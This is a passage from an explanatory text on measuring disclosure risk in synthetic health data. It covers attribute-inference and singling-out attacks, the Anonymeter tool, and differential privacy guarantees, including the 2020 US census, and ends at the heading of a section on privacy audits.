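In a nearest-row attack, the attacker finds the synthetic row closest to the patient on the known columns and copies its diagnosis. If the patient is a woman of 71 and the closest row describes a woman of 72 from the same postcode with epilepsy, the attacker guesses epilepsy. Some versions take a vote among several close rows, but using a single row usually works best.

The attacker trains a classifier on the synthetic table to predict the diagnosis from age, sex, postcode and country of birth, then applies it to the real patient. Because the classifier learns from every row, it picks up general patterns well, so much of its success is usually ordinary prediction rather than leakage.

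*Correct attribution probability (CAP).* The attacker collects all the synthetic rows that match the patient exactly on the known columns. The score is the share of those rows that contain the patient's true diagnosis:

CAP(*x*) = (synthetic rows matching *x* on the known columns and the diagnosis) / (synthetic rows matching *x* on the known columns)

If four rows match the patient and three of them have epilepsy, a patient with epilepsy gets a CAP of 0.75.

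*Disclosure Risk and Data Utility Metrics for Synthetic and Anonymized Data* (Templ, 2026), the manual for an R package, lists several variants. The targeted version, TCAP, starts from a synthetic row, because an attacker sees only synthetic rows. An attacker is most likely to act when all the synthetic rows with the same known values agree on the diagnosis, and a companion measure, WEAP, shows how far they agree. TCAP is the share of real patients with those known values who have the diagnosis in the synthetic row. If three matching synthetic rows all record epilepsy, and four of the five real patients with the same known values have it, WEAP is 1 and TCAP is 0.8. A generalised version, GTCAP, counts numbers as matching when they lie within a chosen radius. The tester has to justify the radius, because Plasencia Palacios and colleagues found that a wider one produces a higher risk score.

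### Anonymeter's three attacks

The best-known tool for this kind of test is Anonymeter, an open-source library developed at the Berlin company Statice and described in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022). It has one attack for each of the three legal criteria of 2014. Each attack makes a set of guesses, 2,000 in most of the paper's experiments, and each guess is either right or wrong.

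In a singling-out attack, each guess is a description that supposedly fits exactly one person in the training data. Anonymeter builds these descriptions in two ways and reports whichever gives the higher risk. The simpler method uses values that occur only once in a column of the synthetic table, and the highest and lowest numbers. The other picks a random synthetic row and combines the values from several of its columns into one description. For a number, the condition is "at least this much" if the value is above the median and "at most this much" if it is below. Anonymeter keeps a combined description only if it fits exactly one synthetic row, and about 24% did. One description from the census dataset Adult described an Asian or Pacific Islander husband from the Philippines with a bachelor's degree and a capital loss of at least 1,902.

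*Linkability.* The attacker has two outside datasets that describe the same people in different columns, for example one with sex and postcode and another with age and number of hospital visits. For each target, Anonymeter searches for the nearest synthetic row twice, once using each dataset's columns. The attack succeeds if both searches find the same row, because the attacker can then join the two halves of the person's data.

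The *inference* attack is the nearest-row attack described above. A guess counts as correct if it matches a categorical value exactly or falls within a set tolerance of a numerical value.

Anonymeter runs each attack against the training patients and against the holdout set, which it calls the control set. It also makes random guesses. If the attack does no better than random guessing, the software warns that the result is void. For Texas hospital records and a differentially private version of the generator CTGAN, only 24% of the singling-out runs beat random guessing.

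### Subtracting what the control group explains

Anonymeter turns the two success rates into a single risk:

R = (*r*_train − *r*_control) / (1 − *r*_control)

Suppose the hospital's inference attack gets the diagnosis right for 840 of 2,000 training patients (42%) and 760 of 2,000 holdout patients (38%). Then R = (0.42 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.04 / 0.62, or 6.5%. Guessing from general patterns alone would give the right diagnosis for 760 of the training patients and the wrong one for the other 1,240. The attack got 80 more right than that, which is 6.5% of 1,240. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for R runs from about 2% to 11%, so some leakage is likely but its size is uncertain.

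For singling out, the two groups should also be the same size, because the chance that a description fits exactly one person depends on how many people are in the group. Anonymeter uses a statistical model to adjust for a smaller control set. The hospital avoids the problem by using equal halves.

The formula becomes unstable when the control group's success is high. If the attack guesses correctly for 96% of training patients and 95% of holdout patients, R is 20%, but the interval runs from below zero to about 40%. Giomi and colleagues therefore left out runs in which control success exceeded 90%. This excluded about 7% of the inference results for the Texas data and 22% of those for the US census.

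That is reasonable statistics, but it can hide the columns that matter most to a hospital. Suppose 2% of patients have epilepsy, and the attack guesses epilepsy for 50 people in each half:

| | Training half | Holdout half |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with epilepsy | 200 | 200 |
| Patients the attack calls epileptic | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, correct | 30 | 10 |
| All guesses correct, including "no epilepsy" | 98.1% | 97.7% |

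An attacker who always answered "no epilepsy" would be right 98% of the time and learn nothing. Under the 90% rule, the hospital would drop this column. Yet the attack's guesses that a patient has epilepsy are right 60% of the time for training patients, compared with 20% for holdout patients. Applying the same formula to those 50 guesses gives a risk of 50%. The random baseline wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it picks evenly among the possible values and gets about half of a yes-or-no column right. For a rare diagnosis, the hospital should count only the guesses that someone has it, in both halves.

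### Randomising the secret value

Annamalai and colleagues remove general patterns in a different way. They change the target's secret value at random before training, so nothing else in the record can predict it. For a yes-or-no secret such as epilepsy, the test goes like this:

1. Pick a random patient whose known columns are unique in the data.
2. Flip a coin and write the result in that patient's epilepsy column.
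3. Train the generator on the altered data and produce a synthetic table.
4. Give the attacker the table and the known columns of every patient, but nobody's epilepsy column.
5. Ask the attacker to guess the coin flip.

Without a leak, the attacker is right half the time, no matter how strongly age predicts epilepsy. The test needs new training runs but no holdout set. The hospital could save time by randomising a hundred patients in one run, which would alter only 1% of the column.

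Randomising a patient's value can also make the record an outlier. If a coin flip assigns a 20-year-old a disease of old age, the generator may memorise the record or smooth it away. The test therefore measures how well the procedure hides a value that doesn't fit the pattern, not how much an attacker would learn about a typical patient, for whom general patterns also help the attacker.

Annamalai and colleagues used this game to test a new attack based on statistics instead of nearby rows. Suppose P and Q are the only women over 70 in a postcode, and Q and R are the only patients there who were born abroad. If the synthetic table implies one case of epilepsy among the women over 70 and none among those born abroad, then Q doesn't have epilepsy and P does. No synthetic row has to resemble P. Synthetic statistics are only approximate, so the attack uses many of them and looks for the set of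 secret values *y* that fits them best:

minimise, over *y*, the sum of |statistic in the synthetic table − statistic implied by the known columns and *y*|

The attack guessed the secret with up to 94.8% accuracy and was up to 9.6 percentage points more accurate than earlier attacks. It worked on randomly chosen people, not just outliers. None of the generators that Annamalai and colleagues tested kept both the attack's accuracy below 60% and the average relative error in the statistics below 0.20. Publishing more synthetic rows made the data more useful but also made the attack much more effective, because the statistics became more precise. The hospital should therefore test a table of the size it plans to publish.

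This attacker has the known columns for everyone in the training data, which is far more than a colleague of one patient would have. A data broker might come close for a census, but for a random half of a hospital's patients it would have to know who was in that half. The hospital can treat the result as a stress test, and a good result would be more reassuring than one from a nearest-row attack.

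### Scores when nothing had leaked

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues ran these attacks in the experiments where they deliberately leaked data. Each score subtracts success on a control group, so it should be near 0 when nothing has leaked. The table shows each score with no inserted risk before the arrow and with the maximum risk after it.

| Table tested | Attack | Adult | Texas | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
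| Unrelated real rows → every training record copied | Nearest row (Anonymeter) | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.13 → 0.99 | 0.22 → 0.96 |
| | Trained model | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.19 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.15 |
| | GTCAP | 0.00 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| | Linkability (Anonymeter) | 0.00 → 0.64 | 0.01 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.63 |
| synthpop, trained normally → overtrained | Nearest row (Anonymeter) | 0.11 → 0.36 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
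| | Trained model | 0.09 → 0.22 | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.00 → 0.03 |
| | GTCAP | 0.08 → 0.45 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.15 |

Most of the scores rose when more data leaked, but several started too high. On the Texas data, the trained model scored 0.66 when synthpop had trained normally, and less after overtraining. It also scored 0.64 on the Texas output of AIM, a differentially private generator whose tables were too poor to be of much use, so these scores can't be measuring leakage.

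One likely cause is that the formula is unstable when control success is high. For the Texas data, the attack predicted a number, and Plasencia Palacios and colleagues scored it by dividing its average error by the column's full range. In a column with a few extreme values, such as hospital charges, almost any prediction has a small error compared with the range. The control score is then close to 1, and dividing by one minus that score magnifies tiny differences.

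Anonymeter's inference attack scored 0.22 on the census data even when the "synthetic" table contained only unrelated real people. Synthpop scored 0.29, and the difference is less than half the standard deviation (0.16) that Plasencia Palacios and colleagues report for synthpop's score. Giomi and colleagues advise serious inspection of any non-zero risk, but their own experiments gave scores near zero when nothing had leaked. The hospital would do better to run the attack first on a table that no training patient could have influenced, then compare its synthetic data's score with that baseline.

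The trained model has the opposite problem on Adult and the census. It reached only 0.45 and 0.15, even when the table contained every training record, because it also predicted the control group well, which left little room for a difference between the groups.

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also tried the randomised baseline on 100 people from the Adult dataset. They concluded that attribute attacks can considerably overestimate the risk to ordinary people, and that nearly all of GTCAP's success on the training data came from general correlations. They prefer this baseline to the control group for synthetic data.

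### What a low Anonymeter score supports

Giomi and colleagues acknowledge that Anonymeter's attacks give only a lower bound on risk. The results of Annamalai and colleagues suggest that the actual risk can be substantially higher, since simple nearest-row attacks like those Anonymeter uses for inference can miss leaks that show up in statistics.

The linkability score is the least reassuring of the three. When Giomi and colleagues copied large shares of the real Adult records into a table, the score stayed at or below 20%. Adult has few columns, and many of them have only a few values, so different people look alike and the attack can't tell which fragments belong together. Giomi and colleagues also found low linkability risk for synthetic data from CTGAN and took this as support for the idea that synthetic data break the link between a record and a person, but a table like Adult can get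 a low score even when it contains real records.

Anonymeter also picks its targets at random and reports an average, so it is poorly suited to measuring the risk to one unusual patient, such as the one from Bhutan. Its simpler singling-out method only uses values that occur once in the synthetic table. If the generator produces "Bhutan" in one row, the method can guess that exactly one patient was born there. If "Bhutan" appears in three rows, the method never makes that guess, although the trace is stronger. Even a correct guess would be one of 2,000 and would raise the success rate by 0.05 percentage points. Giomi and colleagues note that a tester can aim the attacks at particular people, and the hospital should do so for anyone its other tests have flagged.

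The tool has nevertheless become a common reference point. *FEST* (2025), a framework for evaluating synthetic tables, reuses Anonymeter's three attacks, as do Plasencia Palacios and colleagues. *Anonymeter Privacy risk evaluation*, an online guide to the tool, reports that the French data protection authority, CNIL, endorsed it in 2023. That endorsement applies to the method and doesn't establish that any particular table is anonymous. It also predates the EDPB's 2026 draft, which revises the criteria that Anonymeter was built around.

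CNIL has since turned to testing models as well as tables. Its *PANAME* (2025) describes a project with the French cybersecurity agency and other partners to build a tool for auditing the privacy of AI models. It cites a 2024 opinion in which the EDPB held that anyone who wants to treat a model trained on personal data as outside the GDPR will very often have to show that the model resists privacy attacks. Anonymeter can't show this because it only examines a table, so it would not be enough for a hospital that gave outsiders access to its generator.

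### Relative and absolute risk

The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed on three recommendations about attribute disclosure. The term should apply only to members, since releasing the data can't, in this sense, harm someone whose record wasn't in it. Testers should compare an attack's success on members with its success on non-members. They should treat a high relative risk as unacceptable only if the absolute risk is also too high.

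The panel included the last condition because an attacker gains little from an unreliable guess, even if membership improved it. Pilgram and colleagues illustrate this with the AUC for a yes-or-no diagnosis, which here is the chance that the attack ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.4 for members and 0.1 for non-members gives the same difference as 0.9 and 0.6, but only the second pair lets an attacker learn members' diagnoses accurately. These numbers are awkward, because an attacker could reverse the guesses behind an AUC of 0.1 and get 0.9. A rare disease shows the principle more clearly. If membership raises the chance that a guess of epilepsy is correct from 2% to 4%, the risk has doubled, but the guess is still almost always wrong.

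In the hospital's test, 42% of the guessed diagnoses were correct and the relative risk was 6.5%. These modest-looking figures are averages over all 2,000 targets, and an attacker may be able to tell which guesses to trust, for instance when all the matching rows agree. The hospital should therefore also apply the panel's two conditions to the attack's most confident guesses, as in the epilepsy example, where 60% were correct compared with 20% in the holdout set.

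Neither condition has a set numerical limit. Models usually predict their training data slightly better than new data, so some difference will nearly always remain. Pilgram and colleagues say that testers must agree on how much is acceptable. The hospital should set both limits before it sees the results, with a stricter one for columns such as HIV status.

### Accurate guesses about people outside the data

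The panel's rule misses a kind of harm that many people would care about. Suppose the hospital's table accurately shows that people over 60 in one postcode have a high rate of kidney disease, and an insurer raises premiums for all of them. The attack would succeed equally often in both halves, so R would be 0, although thousands of people would be worse off, including some who were never patients.

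Pilgram and colleagues accept that releasing data can harm non-members, but argue that disclosure metrics can't measure this harm and that it needs a broader ethical framework. There is a strong argument for separating this harm from disclosure. Medical research aims to find patterns such as which groups get kidney disease, and a metric that penalised accurate findings would give useless data better scores. A patient also can't avoid this harm by staying out of the dataset, since the pattern would be there anyway.

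The law covers some of these effects. According to the EDPB, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. As in the regulators' loan example, an inference about someone outside the data doesn't make the table personal data. But the inferred fact is personal data, so an insurer that works out a named customer's likely kidney disease has to comply with the GDPR when it uses that fact. Because the duty falls on the insurer, the law gives little protection against insurers outside its reach, which could also use a public table.

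The control group's success rate is useful even though the formula subtracts it. If the attack correctly infers a stigmatised diagnosis for most holdout patients from their age, sex and postcode, the table would let anyone do the same to people who live nearby. The hospital can then ask an ethics committee whether to publish the diagnosis column, or replace the postcode with a larger region.

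## Differential privacy: what a guarantee promises in terms of attack success

Attacks can show the hospital that its table leaks at least a certain amount. To put an upper limit on the leak, the hospital has to add enough random noise when it builds the generator to hide any single patient's effect on the output. Differential privacy (DP) defines how much noise is enough.

### What the definition limits

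Let *D* be the training data with the patient from Bhutan and *D′* the same data without that patient. Let *M* be the whole randomised procedure that turns the data into a published table. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The condition covers every possible patient and dataset, including ones far stranger than the hospital's.

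Ignoring δ, an ε (epsilon) of 0.1 means that any set of tables is at most about 1.11 times as likely with the patient's record as without it. The limit is about 2.7 times at an ε of 1 and about 22,000 times at an ε of 10.

The δ (delta) permits rare exceptions, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that publishes each patient's full record with a probability of 1 in 10,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001, yet with 10,000 patients it publishes one complete record on average. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide written mostly at Google, reports that practitioners often set δ below one divided by the number of people. The examples below use 10⁻⁵, a common choice. When δ is 0, researchers call this pure differential privacy.

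### From the definition to an attacker's error rates

Suppose an attacker reads the published table and declares the patient from Bhutan a member or a non-member. Let *S* be the set of all tables that would lead the attacker to say "member". The TPR is then the probability of getting a table in *S* when the patient is in the data, and the FPR is the same probability when the patient isn't. The definition then gives

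TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

It also applies to the tables outside *S*, which lead the attacker to say "non-member". With *D* and *D′* swapped, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

The TPR can't exceed the smaller of the two limits. At an FPR of 1%, with δ = 0:

| ε | First limit | Second limit | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
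| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 54.6% |
| 10 | above 100% | 99.996% | 99.996% |

A δ of 10⁻⁵ changes these figures by about a thousandth of a percentage point at most. The limits hold even if the attacker knows every other patient's record, has the software and has unlimited computing power. Real attackers usually know much less and do worse.

Pure differential privacy also limits how sure an attacker can become, because no output can multiply the odds that someone is a member by more than e^ε. The insurer searching a region of 400,000 people starts from a 2.5% chance that any given resident is in the training data. The published table can raise that chance to at most 6.5% with an ε of 1, and to at most 58% with an ε of 4. When the hospital ran its crude attack on its unprotected table, about a third of the people it identified as members were in the training data.

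### Mu, and why a single pair misleads

The most common way to achieve differential privacy is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds noise from a bell curve to a count or an average. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with epilepsy, which one patient can change by at most 1. If the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the attacker has to decide whether the published figure came from a bell curve centred on, say, 200 or 201. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is μ (mu), which is 0.5 here.

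A generator satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if no attack on it can beat someone who sees a single draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and has to guess whether its centre is 0 or μ. In symbols,

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If μ is 1.67, the sum is −0.66, and 26% of the curve lies below that point.

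Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show which μ corresponds to common values of ε when the noise is Gaussian. The two columns on the right follow from the formulas above, again at an FPR of 1%:

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | Highest TPR, knowing only the pair | Highest TPR, knowing μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
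| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 26% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 99.996% | 37% |

The gap arises because a Gaussian mechanism satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs at once. Each pair gives a valid limit on the attacker's success, but that limit is exact only near particular error rates. When μ is 1.67, the limit from (8, 10⁻⁵) is exact at an FPR of about one in a hundred million. At an FPR of 1%, the exact limit comes from roughly (2.5, 0.14), a pair that developers are unlikely to advertise because its δ is so large.

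Values of ε are also hard to compare when δ differs, because a vendor can lower its advertised ε just by raising δ. According to conversions by Gomez and colleagues, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

However, a customer who knows only the pair can't rely on the μ in the table. Some procedures that satisfy (8, 10⁻⁵) leak as much as the pair allows, and the careless procedure that occasionally publishes a full record has no finite μ. The vendor has to state that the noise is Gaussian or publish the μ that its accounting software calculated.

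Even μ can mislead when the noise isn't Gaussian. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, compared Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak, at the same variance. Laplace noise looks far safer by ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ (1 against 4.49 for Gaussian) but worse by the smallest valid μ (1.03 against 0.71). The highest TPR an attack can reach is lower with Laplace noise at an FPR of 1% (2.7% against 5.3%) but higher at an FPR of 50% (82% against 76%), so neither is safer in general. Reporting the highest possible TPR at a few stated FPRs is the safest choice.

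### Diagnoses and whole records

The derivation does not depend on the attacker guessing membership, so the same limits apply to other guesses. For example, if *S* is the set of all tables that would lead a colleague to the right diagnosis for a patient, the chance of a correct guess without the patient's record replaces the FPR, and the chance with it replaces the TPR.

In the hospital's inference test, the attacker guessed the diagnosis correctly for 38% of the patients outside the training data. With that baseline, a μ of 0.27 caps the success rate on training patients at 49%, a μ of 0.5 at 58% and a μ of 1.67 at 91%. The baseline for rebuilding a whole record is much lower. If an attacker could rebuild a patient's row once in 10,000 tries when that patient was left out of the training data, including the patient would raise the rate to at most 6 in 10,000 with a μ of 0.5 and 428 in 10,000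 with a μ of 2.

Gomez and colleagues report the same kind of limit for singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction, but they define the baseline as the attacker's success before seeing any output. This works for an attacker who already knows the general patterns, but other attackers can learn them from the table, which differential privacy permits. The attacker's success on people outside the data is therefore a safer baseline.

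### The 2020 US census

The best-known example of a large ε is the US Census Bureau's release of the 2020 counts that states use to draw voting districts, which has a stated ε of 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Taken literally, this guarantee offers almost no protection. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated that it would permit an attack with a TPR of 99.9999997% at an FPR of 1%.

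The Bureau added Gaussian-like noise to the counts and then adjusted them so that, for example, county counts add up to state counts. It tracked privacy loss with a third parameter, ρ (rho), which for Gaussian noise equals μ²/2, and converted it to ε only for reporting. Terada and colleagues found that the reported ε of 19.61 is the sum of two rounded figures, 17.14 for the data on persons and 2.47 for the data on housing. Converting the combined ρ directly gives an ε of 17.44.

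They then worked out the attacker's limits from ρ itself and asked, at each FPR, which ε under pure differential privacy would allow the same TPR. They call this the operationally equivalent ε:

| FPR | Highest TPR from ρ | Equivalent ε | TPR if the noise is treated as exactly Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% |

The last column corresponds to a μ of 2.29. It is an approximation, not a proven limit, but an earlier simulation with a million samples matched it to two decimal places.

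Terada and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge the census mainly by its ε of 19.61. They are right, but the smaller numbers aren't very reassuring either. An attacker who falsely accuses 1% of non-members could still identify up to 70% of members, and the equivalent ε of 4.25 applies only at that FPR. At an FPR of 0.01%, which matters more to someone worried about confident accusations, the Gaussian approximation gives a TPR of 7.7% and an equivalent ε of about 6.6.

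The Bureau published each state's population, the number of housing units in every block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as dormitories, without noise, so the guarantee's limits apply only to comparisons between datasets that agree on all of these figures.

### How a generator spends its budget

Every use of the real data consumes part of the privacy budget, the total ε or μ that the hospital allows itself. If the hospital publishes five tables about the same patients, each with a pure ε of 1, the total can reach 5. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss adds up more slowly, because the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values. Five releases with a μ of 0.27 each have a combined μ of 0.60, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If each table covered different patients, the privacy losses wouldn't add up.

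Computations that use only the noisy output do not weaken the guarantee, a property called post-processing. Once the hospital has trained a generator with differential privacy, it can draw a million rows, publish ten tables or delete rows that describe pregnant men, and the limit on the attacker stays the same. With the methods below, it could also publish the fitted model. Post-processing does not cover steps that use the real records again, such as the similarity filters and exact distance scores described earlier.

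Two popular generators for tables, MST and AIM, work with *marginals*, which are counts for combinations of a few columns, such as the number of women with epilepsy. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the process in five steps, the fourth of them optional:

1. Select the combinations of columns to count.
2. Count them in the real data and add noise.
3. Find a probability distribution for whole records that fits the noisy counts.
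4. Repeat from the first step until the budget is spent.
5. Draw synthetic rows from the final distribution.

Only selecting and counting use the real data, so only they consume the budget. Selection matters because the noise needed grows with the number of pairs measured. The hospital's 15 columns form 105 pairs, and each patient adds 1 to one cell in the counts for each pair. To measure all 105 with a total μ of 0.5, the hospital needs noise with a standard deviation of √105 / 0.5, or about 20, on every count. Noise of that size barely affects a count of 4,900 but badly distorts a count of 100. Measuring only 14 well-chosen pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 7.5.

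MST spends part of its budget finding the most strongly related pairs of columns. It links them in a tree that connects every column, then counts those pairs. In each round, AIM looks for the combination of columns that its current model gets most wrong, allowing for the noise that measuring it would add and for the questions that users most want to answer. It counts that combination, updates the model and repeats until the budget runs out. If the model stops improving, AIM spends more on each later round. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues explain in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) that AIM spends most of its budget on counting because noise harms the counts more than the selection.

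Neural generators usually achieve differential privacy through noisy gradient training, or DP-SGD. At each training step, the software takes a random batch of patients and works out how each one would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed limit to that limit, adds the changes together, adds noise in proportion to the limit and updates the model. Privacy loss accumulates over thousands of steps, but random batches reduce it because most patients play no part in any given step.

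The Gaussian curve usually fits the privacy of this kind of training closely. Gomez and colleagues recalculated the guarantee for an image classifier with an ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and got a μ of 1.57. At an FPR of 10%, this limits any attack to a TPR of 61%, whereas ε and δ alone would allow nearly 100%. As a rule of thumb, they expect a good fit when training takes at least 400 steps and the noise is at least twice the maximum size of one person's contribution.

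### What the number leaves open

*The protected unit.* Most software for tables protects one row. In a table of admissions, a patient with twelve rows and an ε of 1 per row would have a total ε of up to 12, which rules out almost no attack. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest either merging each person's rows into one or capping the number of rows per person and dividing the privacy budget by the cap.

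For the University of Vermont's release of sleep data, Ghasemizade and colleagues modelled students' stress by week of the semester, so each student has several rows. If the software protected single rows, the guarantee for a student with ten weekly rows would have an ε ten times the stated value.

Guarantees also differ in whether they compare the data with and without a person, or with that person replaced by someone else. Replacing someone amounts to removing one person and adding another, so an ε of 2 under replacement is about twice as strong a guarantee as under removal. The census figures use replacement. A fact that several people share, such as an inherited disease in a family of five, gets weaker protection under either definition because it appears in five records.

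Differential privacy does not limit findings about groups that would be nearly the same without any one patient. An insurer could use such a finding to raise premiums in a postcode with a lot of kidney disease, whatever the value of ε.

A differential privacy guarantee fails if the list of values a column may take is built from the real data. Suppose the hospital's software builds its list of countries this way and then runs AIM with an ε of 0.1. A single synthetic row with "Bhutan" then proves that the patient was in the training data, despite the low ε. Using a public list of all countries avoids this, because "Bhutan" may then appear by chance whether or not the patient was included.

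Numeric columns cause the same problem. If the software takes the highest age from the data, one patient aged 109 sets the limit of the scale. Choosing bins in advance avoids this but can distort the data. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of capital gains in the Adult dataset, where values range from 0 to 100,000 but 91% are exactly 0. With 100 equal bins, all the zeros fall in the bin from 0 to 1,000, and the generator may turn them into values around 500. Bins fitted to the data work much better, but fitting them uses part of the privacy budget.

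Software often skips this step. Ganev and colleagues write that existing tools for synthetic data either build the list of categories from the data without counting this against the privacy budget or don't support such columns at all. Their own pipeline uses 10% of the budget to choose bins and categories. It keeps a category only if its noisy count passes a threshold, which would almost certainly exclude "Bhutan".

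Choosing ε after looking at the results is another use of the raw data. Ghasemizade and colleagues tried budgets from 1 to 100, compared each table with the real one and recommended 5. The differential privacy guarantee does not cover that comparison. The leak from one such choice is probably small, but the hospital could avoid it by tuning the generator on a public dataset with similar columns.

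### The dispute over epsilon

The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to 0, and that testers should examine differentially private tables with the same metrics as any other table. Two of the thirteen experts were uncertain, mainly because they wanted a small ε instead of one close to 0.

Pilgram and colleagues respond that researchers don't agree on what counts as a small ε. The papers they cite use or accept values from 0.1 to just under 10, and companies and governments have used values from 0.1 to above 18. They argue that because the limit grows exponentially with ε, a large value is a poor guide to the actual risk, which also depends on the analysis and on how the software adds noise.

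Many researchers in differential privacy share the complaint about ε. Gomez and colleagues argue that a single (ε, δ) pair gives an incomplete and potentially misleading picture, but they propose reporting μ or the whole curve of TPR against FPR rather than relying on attacks. Their paper answers the objection that ε has no clear meaning, though it wasn't written as a reply to the panel. For Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 0.1 allows a TPR of 1.1% at an FPR of 1%, and an ε of 10 allows 37%. These figures have the same meaning for any generator or dataset, and the curve also limits how well an attacker can infer diagnoses or reconstruct whole records.

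The panel still has a point, because the guarantee limits an attack's success but doesn't estimate it. If a generator has a μ of 2, the best attack on it might have a TPR anywhere between 1% and 37% at an FPR of 1%. A generator too coarse to reflect any individual can have the same μ as one that leaks everything the noise allows. The hospital would want to know which kind it has. A successful attack could show that the leak is serious, but a failed one couldn't prove that it isn't.

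How much testing adds therefore depends on μ. At 0.27, the limit on the TPR is 2.0%, against 1% for guessing, and an attack would be most useful for finding a fault in the software. The panel's requirement that ε be close to 0 seems stricter than necessary here, since an ε of 1 already gives an attacker very little advantage. At the census's 2.29, the gap between guessing and the limit is wide enough for attacks to be informative. Testers also need metrics that apply to both generators when they compare a differentially private one with an ordinary one, because the ordinary one has no curve to report.

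Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong, but they also want data holders to test the output before sharing it.

The US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees in 2025 (SP 800-226). According to Terada and colleagues, NIST warns there that reporting one (ε, δ) pair with a small, fixed δ can make the limit on attacks much looser than it needs to be. NIST also notes that a full curve is harder to interpret and compare than a single number. Terada and colleagues propose reporting the range of the equivalent ε between two stated FPRs, together with the original parameters. For the census, that range is 2.93 to 4.25 between FPRs of 1% and 10%.

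A hospital whose guarantee has a μ of 0.5 could state more directly that no attack can exceed a TPR of 0.5% at an FPR of 0.1%, 3.4% at 1%, or 22% at 10%. It should add that the protected unit is the patient, that the comparison is between the data with and without one patient, and that the privacy budget includes the choice of bins.

### The cost in data quality

Ghasemizade and colleagues measured what the noise did to their study of about 600 students. They trained a model to predict stress from survey answers and scored it with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the average. On a second dataset, from the students' rings, they repeated a published analysis of how stress changes when a student sleeps an hour longer than usual. They used AIM throughout:

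| ε | R² for predicting stress | Change in stress score per extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.710 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.386 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.606 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.680 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 0.693 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 0.641 | −0.94 |
| 100 | 0.733 | −0.68 |

At their recommended ε of 5, predictions are nearly as good as with the real data, but the effect of sleep is only about a third of its real size. At an ε of 1 the effect has the wrong sign, so a reader would conclude that more sleep goes with more stress. The figures rise and fall as ε grows, and at 100 the synthetic data do better than the real data, so small differences between rows are probably due to chance in the noise.

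A study of 600 people is a hard case because the noise needed for a given μ doesn't depend on the number of people. A count that is off by 20 is a serious error in a table of 600 but a trivial one in a table of a million. Ganev and colleagues ran AIM on four standard datasets at values of ε from 0.5 to 5. On average, about 2.2% of the records would have to move to a different cell to match the real counts for pairs of columns, and 5.6% for sets of three. When the software also had to choose the bins and categories privately, these errors rose to 2.8% and 7.6%.

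Better accounting recovers some of the loss. Ganev and colleagues reanalysed AIM with μ in place of ρ, and errors fell by about 3% at the same ε. Choosing the noise from a target for attack success helped much more, improving data quality on Adult by 51% at the same level of risk. If the hospital wants an attacker's TPR never to exceed the FPR by more than 20 percentage points, a μ of 0.5 is enough. Relying on the (ε, δ) pair alone, it would need an ε of about 0.4, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ means a μ of about 0.11 and more than four times as much noise.

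Ponomareva and colleagues report that under differential privacy, methods based on marginals, particularly AIM, still beat neural generators on most realistic tables. One neural model did better on two datasets designed to have complex relationships among many columns. Generators based on language models, covered in the section on images and text, are improving.

Noise of 7.5 on each count obscures small groups the most. The hospital's 200 patients with epilepsy remain visible, but a group of five people born in the same country does not. The patient from Bhutan is well hidden for the same reason. A researcher who wants to compare patients by origin would get better results if the hospital used a fixed public list to group countries into a few large regions before training, so that each count is large relative to the noise.

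## Checking a guarantee against attacks: privacy audits

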